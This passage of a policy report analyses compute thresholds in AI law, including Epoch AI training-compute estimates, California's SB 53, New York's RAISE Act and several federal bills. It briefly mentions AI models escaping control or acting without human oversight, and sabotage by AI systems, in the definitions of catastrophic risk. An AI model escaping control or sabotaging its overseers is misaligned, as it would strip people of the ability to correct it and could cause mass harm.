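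Transformer attributes the choice to a shortage of chips. Each earlier GPT model had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, so continuing the pattern with GPT-5 would have required a pre-training run of roughly 10^27 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that this would take at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs, and probably more. The company also needed chips to run experiments and serve users, and serving users alone took 44% of its compute by one estimate. Tying up around half of the chips for three months would have been irresponsible, in You's view.

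In You's view, a hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, though ambitious. That is growth of 4.6 times a year, the same rate as in the formula. A hundredfold increase every two years would require tenfold growth each year, which he called unrealistic.

OpenAI could also improve its models through reinforcement learning, which had recently produced large gains in reasoning with a small fraction of the compute used for pre-training. The resulting models use more compute for inference (running the finished model), which training thresholds don't include.

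The shift makes it matter more whether a law counts the stages of training together, which BIS's 2024 proposal left unclear. If they are counted together, a model pre-trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed the threshold once reinforcement learning added a little over half as much again. By late 2025, according to Transformer, the cost of post-training was becoming comparable to that of pre-training.

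This is also why the pause in pre-training may be temporary. Epoch AI's researchers expected that post-training could not keep growing at that rate for much more than a year, and that larger pre-training runs would then become attractive again. They expected GPT-6 to use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, too late for Epoch AI's August table.

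Other limits on growth last longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs and thinks this source of growth may end around 2027. A developer planning too long a run would do better to wait for faster chips, and the May 2025 forecast puts the upper limit at about nine months. The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than training runs have. Epoch AI finds that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year, its share of the new chips would have to double every year, which cannot go on for long.

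### Strong models far below the threshold

Developers have also needed less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI's table shows this by listing training compute next to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.6 (135.3–143.0) |
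| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.1 (137.0–143.6) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 (144.7–153.7) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 (147.3–156.3) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.4 (145.5–154.7) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 (146.9–156.9) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | no estimate | 161.3 (158.4–170.3) |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are open-weight models. Their training compute estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten, but even the upper bounds are below 10^26 FLOP, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's just under it at 9.7 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's central estimate is also about 3% below the European threshold.

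The formula based on parameters and tokens shows what sort of model produces such totals. With 50 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, the result is almost the same as the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

6 × 5 × 10^10 × 3.2 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the estimate for Kimi K2.5. These parameter and token counts are only examples that fit the total.

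Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, from February 2026, requires less guesswork. The label 397B-A17B in its name means that it has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. An earlier Qwen model with 22 billion active parameters took an estimated 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies about 36 trillion tokens. If Alibaba used the same amount of data again:

6 × 1.7 × 10^10 × 3.6 × 10^13 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

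This is less than 4% of the American threshold. To reach 10^26 with 17 billion active parameters, Alibaba would have needed about 980 trillion tokens, 27 times as many as it used. Developers of models with so few active parameters are therefore very unlikely to exceed the threshold by accident.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a fortieth of GPT-4.5's estimated compute and scored 12 points higher on the index, and the confidence intervals for the two scores don't overlap. Its score would have led the index until GPT-5 came out in August 2025, even though its training compute was only about a tenth of the US threshold.

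Better training methods probably explain only part of this. Estimates of algorithmic progress cited by Epoch AI range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, meaning that the compute needed for a given capability falls by that factor annually. Going from GPT-4.5 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 14 months would take a factor of about 24 a year. Several other things may have contributed:

- GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so it didn't have the benefit of long working-out before each answer.
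- GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 may have been poor value for their compute, which makes any later model look efficient by comparison.
- Developers can use distillation, in which they train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 when it trained small Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1. The usual estimates count only the smaller model's own training.
- Benchmark scores may overstate how capable a model is at other tasks, particularly if its developer trained it with the benchmarks in mind.

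The first of these matters especially for a compute threshold, because a model with modest training compute can perform like a larger one if its users pay for more inference.

Compute may still matter at the frontier. GPT-5.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both came out in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored nearly 12 points higher. The best models have recently gained 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so that is a lead of about ten months. The companies with the highest scores also have some of the largest clusters, but without compute estimates for their models, outsiders cannot tell how much of the lead came from larger training runs.

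### How large the biggest runs are in late 2026

Grok 4's training run is still the largest with a published estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the threshold. Epoch AI's summary of its main findings listed it as the largest known run in September 2026, but that summary may be somewhat out of date. It also named a data centre with the power of 700,000 H100 chips as the world's largest, and by November Epoch AI listed one more than twice as big.

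The figure most often mentioned for the largest models of 2026, about 10^27 FLOP, is a claim that outside commentators base on how many chips they think a company had and how long it could have used them. Epoch AI's August table has no independent estimate for the year's leading closed models. Transformer considered a similar claim about a 2025 xAI run dubious.

Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, the headroom formula reaches 10^27 FLOP after five or six months, around the turn of the year, and gives 3 to 4 × 10^27 by early November 2026. You, who based his forecast on how companies would divide up their chips, expected no new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. His forecast covers only pre-training, so a model could reach 10^27 FLOP in total before then without proving him wrong.

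Hardware is no longer the obstacle. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and Epoch AI puts its capacity at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation in the 16-bit format, all of it together would perform:

1.5 × 10^6 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 5.9 × 10^20 operations a second

At that speed, a run would pass 10^26 FLOP in just under two days and 10^27 in about 20. A fifth of the site could also reach 10^27 in 100 days. The company may be using the chips for something else, so this only shows that a run of that size is possible.

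The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) invites predictions about whether a model trained with at least 10^27 FLOP will appear before June 2027. The organisers will prefer a developer's statement to any outside estimate. If the developer says nothing, the organisers will wait for an estimate, even a speculative one.

The missing figures would also make a relative threshold hard to set. If Grok 4 is the largest run, a threshold at one tenth of the frontier would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-5 would probably exceed it. If a developer has reached 10^27 FLOP, the threshold should be 10^26, the same as the fixed threshold of 2023.

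## September 2025 to 2026: SB 53 adopts a number already passed

Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills, and both used a threshold of 10^26 operations. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, Epoch AI's estimates put at least two released models above that threshold, xAI's Grok 3 (February 2025) and Grok 4 (July 2025). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 may have been a third, but Epoch AI did not raise its estimate for that model above the threshold until later.

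When the 2023 executive order used 10^26 FLOP as a threshold, it separated the models on the market from the next generation, but by the time of SB 53 some companies had already passed it. Wiener's description of the threshold changed accordingly. In April 2024, he told a Senate committee that it exceeded the compute of any existing model. In his statement for a July 2025 hearing, printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he said that the bill applied only to companies that had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, and that these companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

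Grok 4's training compute was about five times the threshold. Training compute grows by roughly that factor each year, so SB 53's threshold was about a year behind the largest known run when it became law. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP was similarly far behind in December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra.

A threshold that far behind the frontier would give poor early warning of the next generation of models. But SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish how they manage their models' risks, and that requirement has no effect until a developer passes the threshold.

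### What counts toward 10^26

As signed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. This definition excludes specialised biological models of any size, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the executive order's lower threshold for them.

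The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also reads the definition as cumulative. The definition settles whether separate stages count together, which the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal had left open.

Suppose a developer trains a model in these steps:

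| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Running total | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | no |
| Reinforcement learning, then release of version 1 | 2 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | no |
| More reinforcement learning, then release of version 2 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 | yes |

Version 2 is a frontier model, although no single training stage came close to 10^26 FLOP and it may have the same number of parameters as version 1. If the law counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, neither version would qualify. They worried about having to measure compute repeatedly, but a developer can keep a running total from its own logs.

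A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model and has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it. A company can therefore have duties before its run passes the threshold. In the example, the developer becomes a frontier developer at the latest when it starts the last stage, if it intends to finish that stage. If it had planned the stage from the beginning, it was arguably already a frontier developer when it released version 1, but only the company knows what it intended.

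The definition also seems to exclude companies that adapt other people's models. If a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and adds 5 × 10^25 of its own, the resulting model has a total of 2.5 × 10^26. But the start-up used only 5 × 10^25, so on a literal reading it is not a frontier developer and has no duties under SB 53, even though it made the changes and the original developer did not. SB 1047 would have made the start-up responsible for the new model if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

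The counting rule does not mention synthetic data or discarded test runs. It also does not mention distillation, so when a small model is trained on a frontier model's answers, probably only the compute from the small model's own training counts.

### What the governor's experts advised

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. It considers four things that a threshold could measure:

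- the developer, for example by its number of employees;
- the resources that went into the model, such as training compute;
- the model itself, through its results on tests of dangerous abilities;
- its impact, for example the number of commercial users.

The group mainly advised lawmakers to choose a measure that fits the purpose of the rule. A law against misuse would use test results, and a law meant to spare start-ups might use head count or revenue. The group said lawmakers should then consider when the quantity becomes known, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Training compute is known early enough for rules about how to train, while test results and the number of users come too late.

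The group nevertheless concluded that compute should not be the only test. Some of its reasons, such as better algorithms, had already been raised in 2024. It also pointed out that models for different kinds of data use very different amounts of compute, and that training compute does not reflect how many people will use a model. Developers were shifting computation from training to answering questions, and distillation and synthetic data made training compute harder to count. The group thought compute thresholds, if lawmakers used them at all, might work best as an easy first filter for developers that deserve more scrutiny.

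It was more critical of general measures of company size. DeepSeek had shown that a small company could develop an influential model, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could look small by head count. A size test might also cover large companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

SB 53 follows some of this advice. The law uses compute to determine which developers it covers, and the larger ones must explain which capabilities they test for and at what level they consider a model dangerous. Developers set these capability thresholds themselves, so the state leaves most of the closer examination to them. The group had also wanted a way to change the metric as well as its value, and the law has the state's Department of Technology review the definitions every year.

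### How the revenue test entered the bill

The bill's text of 8 July 2025 covered any "large developer", which it defined by compute alone as a person who had trained or begun training a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. At the hearing on 16 July, Wiener agreed to committee amendments that also required more than $100 million in annual revenue. The committee took the revenue figure from a proposal that Anthropic, a developer likely to be covered, had published nine days earlier.

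The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the change by quoting the working group's conclusion that compute works best as a first filter. This was an odd use of the advice, because the group wanted the filter to lead to closer scrutiny, and a company's revenue doesn't show what its model can do. The group had also cautioned against this kind of developer-level test. The committee's other reason, sparing smaller start-ups, was better and fits the group's principle that a threshold should match its purpose.

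Amendments on 5 September raised the figure to $500 million. They also created two tiers, so a developer that passed the compute threshold but earned less than $500 million kept some basic duties. The signed law applies the revenue test to the previous calendar year and counts the revenue of affiliates, such as a parent company.

The effect of the changes depended on the company's revenue:

| Invented developer | Text of 8 July | After the July amendments | Signed law |
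|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 model, $50 million revenue | all duties | none | basic duties |
| 10^26 model, $300 million revenue | all duties | all duties | basic duties |
| 10^26 model, $2 billion revenue | all duties | all duties | all duties |
| largest model below 10^26, $2 billion revenue | none | none | none |

The September changes therefore narrowed the heavier duties but restored lighter ones for the smallest companies with large models.

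They also narrowed which models need transparency reports. Under the July text, a developer with one training run above 10^26 FLOP had to publish a report for every new foundation model it released, including smaller ones. The signed law requires reports only for frontier models. OpenAI's models from before the law took effect illustrate the difference. If GPT-4.5 exceeded 10^26 FLOP, as Epoch AI now estimates, the July text would have made OpenAI a large developer and required a report for a release like GPT-5. The signed law would not require one if the central estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is right. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the signed law could exempt a developer's more capable model because it was trained with less compute.

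The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that the bill should focus on a model's risk and not on the developer's size. They accurately quoted the working group's warning and its example of DeepSeek, but the example doesn't support their case against the revenue test. DeepSeek's models with known compute estimates used less than 10^26 FLOP, so removing the revenue test would not have brought the company under the law. Only a lower compute threshold or a capability test could have covered it.

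A well-funded start-up would be a better example. Suppose it raises $2 billion, spends $200 million to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and earns $40 million in its first year. Its model might be as dangerous as any rival's, but the company would have only the basic duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

Still, a revenue test made practical sense. In March 2024, Jack Clark put the cost of a 10^26 run at $104 million. If computing speed per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, the same run would cost about $70 million when Newsom signed SB 53 and about $50 million by the end of 2026. As more companies become able to afford such runs, the revenue test limits the heavier duties to those with the money to bear them.

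### The duties of each tier

The basic duties apply to every frontier developer, and large frontier developers have several more.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new frontier model on release, such as intended uses and restrictions | yes | yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | yes | yes |
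| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | yes | yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers | yes | yes |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year | no | yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | no | yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally, normally every three months | no | yes |
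| Provide an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns | no | yes |
| Pay civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | no | yes |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

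SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that publishes nothing breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it, although its employees can sue over retaliation. Unlike the rest of the law, the retaliation protections extend to models below 10^26 FLOP, because they cover warnings about any of a frontier developer's foundation models.

SB 53 does not require a shutdown capability or stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. The July text counted any theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, but the signed law counts a theft only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would generally not have to report it under SB 53.

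### Why the companies could accept being covered

Concessions made after the July hearing to address opponents' concerns included dropping independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training run cost. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of a model's compute cost, or $49 million for that run, for a first offence that caused serious harm or an imminent threat.

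Anthropic supported SB 53. In its letter to the committee, it contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. It wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar policies. A company that already publishes a system card, a long document on a model's abilities and safety tests, can use it as the transparency report the bill requires, so being above the threshold means little extra work.

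Anthropic also had a competitive reason to support a mandate. It argued in its letter that without a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. A mandate requires little extra work from Anthropic if it already runs these programmes, and it prevents competitors from gaining an advantage by dropping theirs.

The Chamber of Commerce and its allies remained opposed unless the bill was amended, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, although the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. In 2024 the Chamber's coalition had attacked the compute threshold and predicted that it would be obsolete within a year. The parts of its 2025 letter that the committee printed instead concern the revenue test, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties, and contain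 no request for a higher compute threshold.

SB 53's light duties probably explain much of this. A company above the threshold in SB 1047 might have had to withhold a model, so the choice of number could affect its whole business. SB 53 requires the company to publish documents, which is a much smaller burden if it is covered unnecessarily. The Senate gave the bill final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

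The bill's supporters gave up a lot for this. SB 53 can reveal that a developer has poor safety practices, but it doesn't let the state require more than the developer has promised. The legislature also conceded part of Newsom's 2024 objection, acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and leaving those risks to future legislation.

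### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic had published its Frontier Compliance Framework 13 days earlier, announcing it in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). The framework describes how the company assesses and limits risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It also covers how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

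Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. Because SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks, they have a reason to put modest promises in the binding document and more ambitious ones elsewhere. But a company that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic cited this kind of protection against companies quietly abandoning their commitments as an advantage of the law.

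Much of the information that SB 53 generated in 2026 was not public. Summaries of risks from internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential. Incident reports and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state's annual summaries of these reports start in January 2027 and are anonymised and aggregated, so they may show how many incidents the state reviewed but not which developers were involved.

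The law creates no public register of frontier developers and no procedure for a company to ask the state whether it is one. Each developer decides for itself whether it is covered, and only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty. Six months after the law took effect, the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) was still advising companies that develop or deploy frontier models to work out whether it applied to them. Offering another company's model does not make a business a frontier developer, because the definition depends on training.

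### Can an outsider tell which models are covered?

Readers usually can't tell from the disclosures SB 53 requires whether a model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The basic transparency report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. Neither the report nor the summaries have to state training compute, or the number of parameters, tokens or chips from which someone could calculate it.

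Outside estimates can show whether a model passed 10^26 FLOP only in the clearest cases. Grok 4 is so far above the threshold that it almost certainly qualifies. Epoch AI's error band for GPT-4.5 runs from 3.8 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, which includes the threshold. The leading closed models released in the first half of 2026 have no published estimate. SB 53's counting rule makes estimation harder because an outsider would need to know the compute for every later round of reinforcement learning as well as the original run.

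A company's compliance documents can supply some of the missing evidence. Anthropic calls itself a frontier developer and says it uses its framework to comply with SB 53. If it has classified itself correctly, it has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. This is better evidence than Epoch AI's speculative 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4, but it doesn't identify the model.

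When a company publishes nothing, it is harder to tell whether it is below the threshold or breaking the law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had warned that letting regulated companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them can lead to "widespread null compliance", and cited earlier AI policy in New York as an example. The risk is probably small for the best-known developers, which have published safety policies for years and would attract attention if they stopped. It is greater for a less prominent company with a total of around 10^26, because a modest undercount of later training would put it below the threshold.

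The working group suggested that whoever operates the computers might be able to verify training compute. But SB 53 doesn't require cloud companies to report their customers' training runs, and a developer such as xAI runs its own data centre. Employees could reveal the true total, but the law's whistleblower protections cover only those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. The September amendments also removed contractors from those protections. An engineer who keeps the training logs may therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Attorney General could presumably obtain the logs in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect that the total exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

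## 2026: New York, Illinois and Congress reuse the number

The 2023 executive order applied to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". After the order was revoked, California used most of that wording in SB 53, and a New York law and three proposals in Congress repeat it with small changes.

Developers had already passed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, so legislators probably kept the number because companies and other legislatures already used it. The dollar thresholds varied much more from one text to the next, and they increasingly determined which companies had serious duties.

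| Text | Compute test | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in 2025 | more than 10^26, or distilled from such a model | compute cost over $100 million ($5 million if distilled), and over $100 million in total | amended before taking effect |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | more than 10^26 | revenue over $500 million a year for large developers | law, effective 1 January 2027 |
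| SB 315, Illinois | probably 10^26, unconfirmed | unconfirmed | final status unconfirmed |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, US Senate, 2025 | more than 10^26 | none | not enacted as of February 2026 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | more than 10^26 | revenue over $50 million a year for any developer, $500 million for a large one | discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, US House, July 2026 | more than 10^26 | none for the lowest tier; revenue and spending for the upper two | in House committees in September 2026 |

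### New York drops its cost and distillation tests

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill text from the New York State Senate defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, the same conditions as in SB 1047, or a model made by distilling a frontier model. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a distilled model counted only if its own compute cost more than $5 million.

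The distillation clause addressed a gap that remains in SB 53. At Jack Clark's 2024 price of $69.4 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause could cover a model trained with about a fourteenth of the compute set by the main threshold.

The clause on distilled models would have affected fewer companies than this suggests, because the duties fell only on "large developers", which had to have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. A start-up that distilled a rival's model for $8 million would have become a large developer only with its thirteenth such model. The clause would mainly have prevented a company that had already trained a very expensive model from treating its smaller distilled models as exempt.

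The $100 million condition had the same weakness as the one in SB 1047, because falling computing prices let larger runs cost less than that. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before, $100 million will buy about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027, when the law takes effect. A company could then have trained a model with 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP without being covered by the law.

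Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the law into line with SB 53 and put the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of enforcing it.

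Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a frontier model under the amended law as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The cost condition and the distillation clause appear to be gone. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a large one and must publish safety protocols. According to National Law Review, the new revenue test is meant to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

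The change shifts the main duties from companies that spend heavily on training to companies that earn a lot:

| Invented developer | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model costing $60 million; $2 billion revenue | not covered | large frontier developer |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP model costing $150 million; $50 million revenue | large developer | frontier developer, but not a large one |

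Revenue is easier to check than compute cost, at least for companies that publish accounts, but it is a worse indicator of what a company is training.

### Illinois and the Senate bill

Illinois's SB 315 is the least certain case of a bill reusing the 10^26 threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups it with SB 53, the RAISE Act and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. This makes it likely, but not certain, that SB 315 uses a 10^26 definition.

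Unlike SB 53, the Illinois bill calls for annual safety audits by third parties, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. California dropped its audit requirement before passing SB 53. Anthropic supported the Massachusetts bill, while OpenAI objected to its AI provisions and suggested that lawmakers there consider audits like those in the Illinois bill.

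US Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" by the 10^26 FLOP threshold and has no financial test. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers of systems above the threshold would have to take part and give the department whatever it requested, including code, training data and model weights.

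A developer that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

According to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, the programme is meant to give Congress empirical data for later regulation. Newsom had asked for evidence of this kind when he vetoed SB 1047. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, based on a copy from February 2026, lists the bill as proposed but not enacted.

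### A revenue test that misses a rich laboratory

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act in June 2026 as a discussion draft, meaning they published it for comment without introducing it as a bill. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner and that Trahan cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as her reason for joining.

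The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a frontier model much as SB 53 does, but applies a revenue test even to the lower tier. Under the draft, a company that earned $50 million or less in the previous calendar year is not a frontier developer, however large its model, and one that earned more than $500 million is a large frontier developer.

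Suppose a new laboratory raises several billion dollars and trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4. Over three years it spends $1.5 billion on AI development, while its annual revenue rises from $5 million to $15 million and then $40 million. The draft would place no frontier-developer duties on it, because its latest annual revenue is under $50 million. SB 53 would still impose its basic duties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the two House texts, made the same criticism of the draft, that a laboratory with plenty of capital and no revenue could train frontier models and have no frontier-developer duties.

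### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The act turns one part of the draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the compute threshold but has three tiers. The lowest tier depends on compute alone, while the financial tests for the upper two cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

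| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no test | no test | transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion | also a published safety framework, an annual independent audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion | also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

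*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts about five companies in the top tier.

The hypothetical laboratory is now covered. Its model makes it a frontier developer, and its $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in spending over three years make it a large frontier developer.

The laboratory qualifies because the revenue test is now so low. The threshold is $50 million over three years, or less than $17 million a year, compared with $500 million a year for a large developer in the June draft. Adding a spending test can only remove companies from an upper tier, because a company must pass both tests to reach it.

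The spending test makes such a low figure workable. With a revenue test alone, a supermarket chain that trained a single 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model would be in the same tier as an AI laboratory. Under the FRONTIER Act, the chain stays in the lowest tier unless it spends at least $1 billion on AI development.

A laboratory that spends $8 billion in three years and earns nothing still falls in the lowest tier, where it doesn't have to publish a framework or undergo an audit. A spending test without a revenue test would cover this laboratory and still leave out the supermarket. For large developers, the revenue condition seems only to exempt companies that have not yet begun selling much.

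Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, so two such runs would come to $980 million, just below the bill's $1 billion limit. But the bill also counts spending on AI development, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, even if the company records it as an investment instead of an expense. A developer able to train two models of that size would almost certainly exceed the limit.

Under the bill, both amounts are recalculated on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company can enter a higher tier partway through a year. SB 53 instead uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A new large developer gets at least 90 days to publish its framework and arrange an audit.

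The definition of an affiliate may have a gap, because it covers only companies linked "through an intermediary". Read literally, it excludes a parent company that owns a laboratory directly, so the parent's revenue and spending would not count toward the laboratory's totals. The wording, which also appears in the June draft, is probably a drafting mistake.

Even the lowest tier is somewhat stricter than SB 53 on incidents. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), lists any unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident, whereas SB 53 counts theft of the weights only if it leads to death or injury.

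The *FRONTIER Act* has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan (2026). In early September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee.

### Anthropic's proposal for 10^25

Anthropic had meanwhile suggested a threshold ten times lower. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework* of June, recommended that federal rules apply to a developer that meets both of these conditions:

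- it develops models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Because of the "or" in the second condition, the laboratory that spent $8 billion in three years without earning anything would be covered. It must have spent more than $1 billion in at least one of those years. The smaller laboratory that spent $1.5 billion over three years would not be covered if it spent $500 million each year.

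Anthropic explains the number only by saying that it based the thresholds on its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. It expects that the necessary compute may fall and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as the companies that would meet both conditions.

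On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly offering lawmakers a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would have outside evaluators examine developers and their models, and would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

The public accounts do not confirm the widespread assumption that the draft uses 10^25 FLOP. Neither CNA nor Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives a compute threshold. Baker Botts describes the money test but explicitly attributes it to the June framework.

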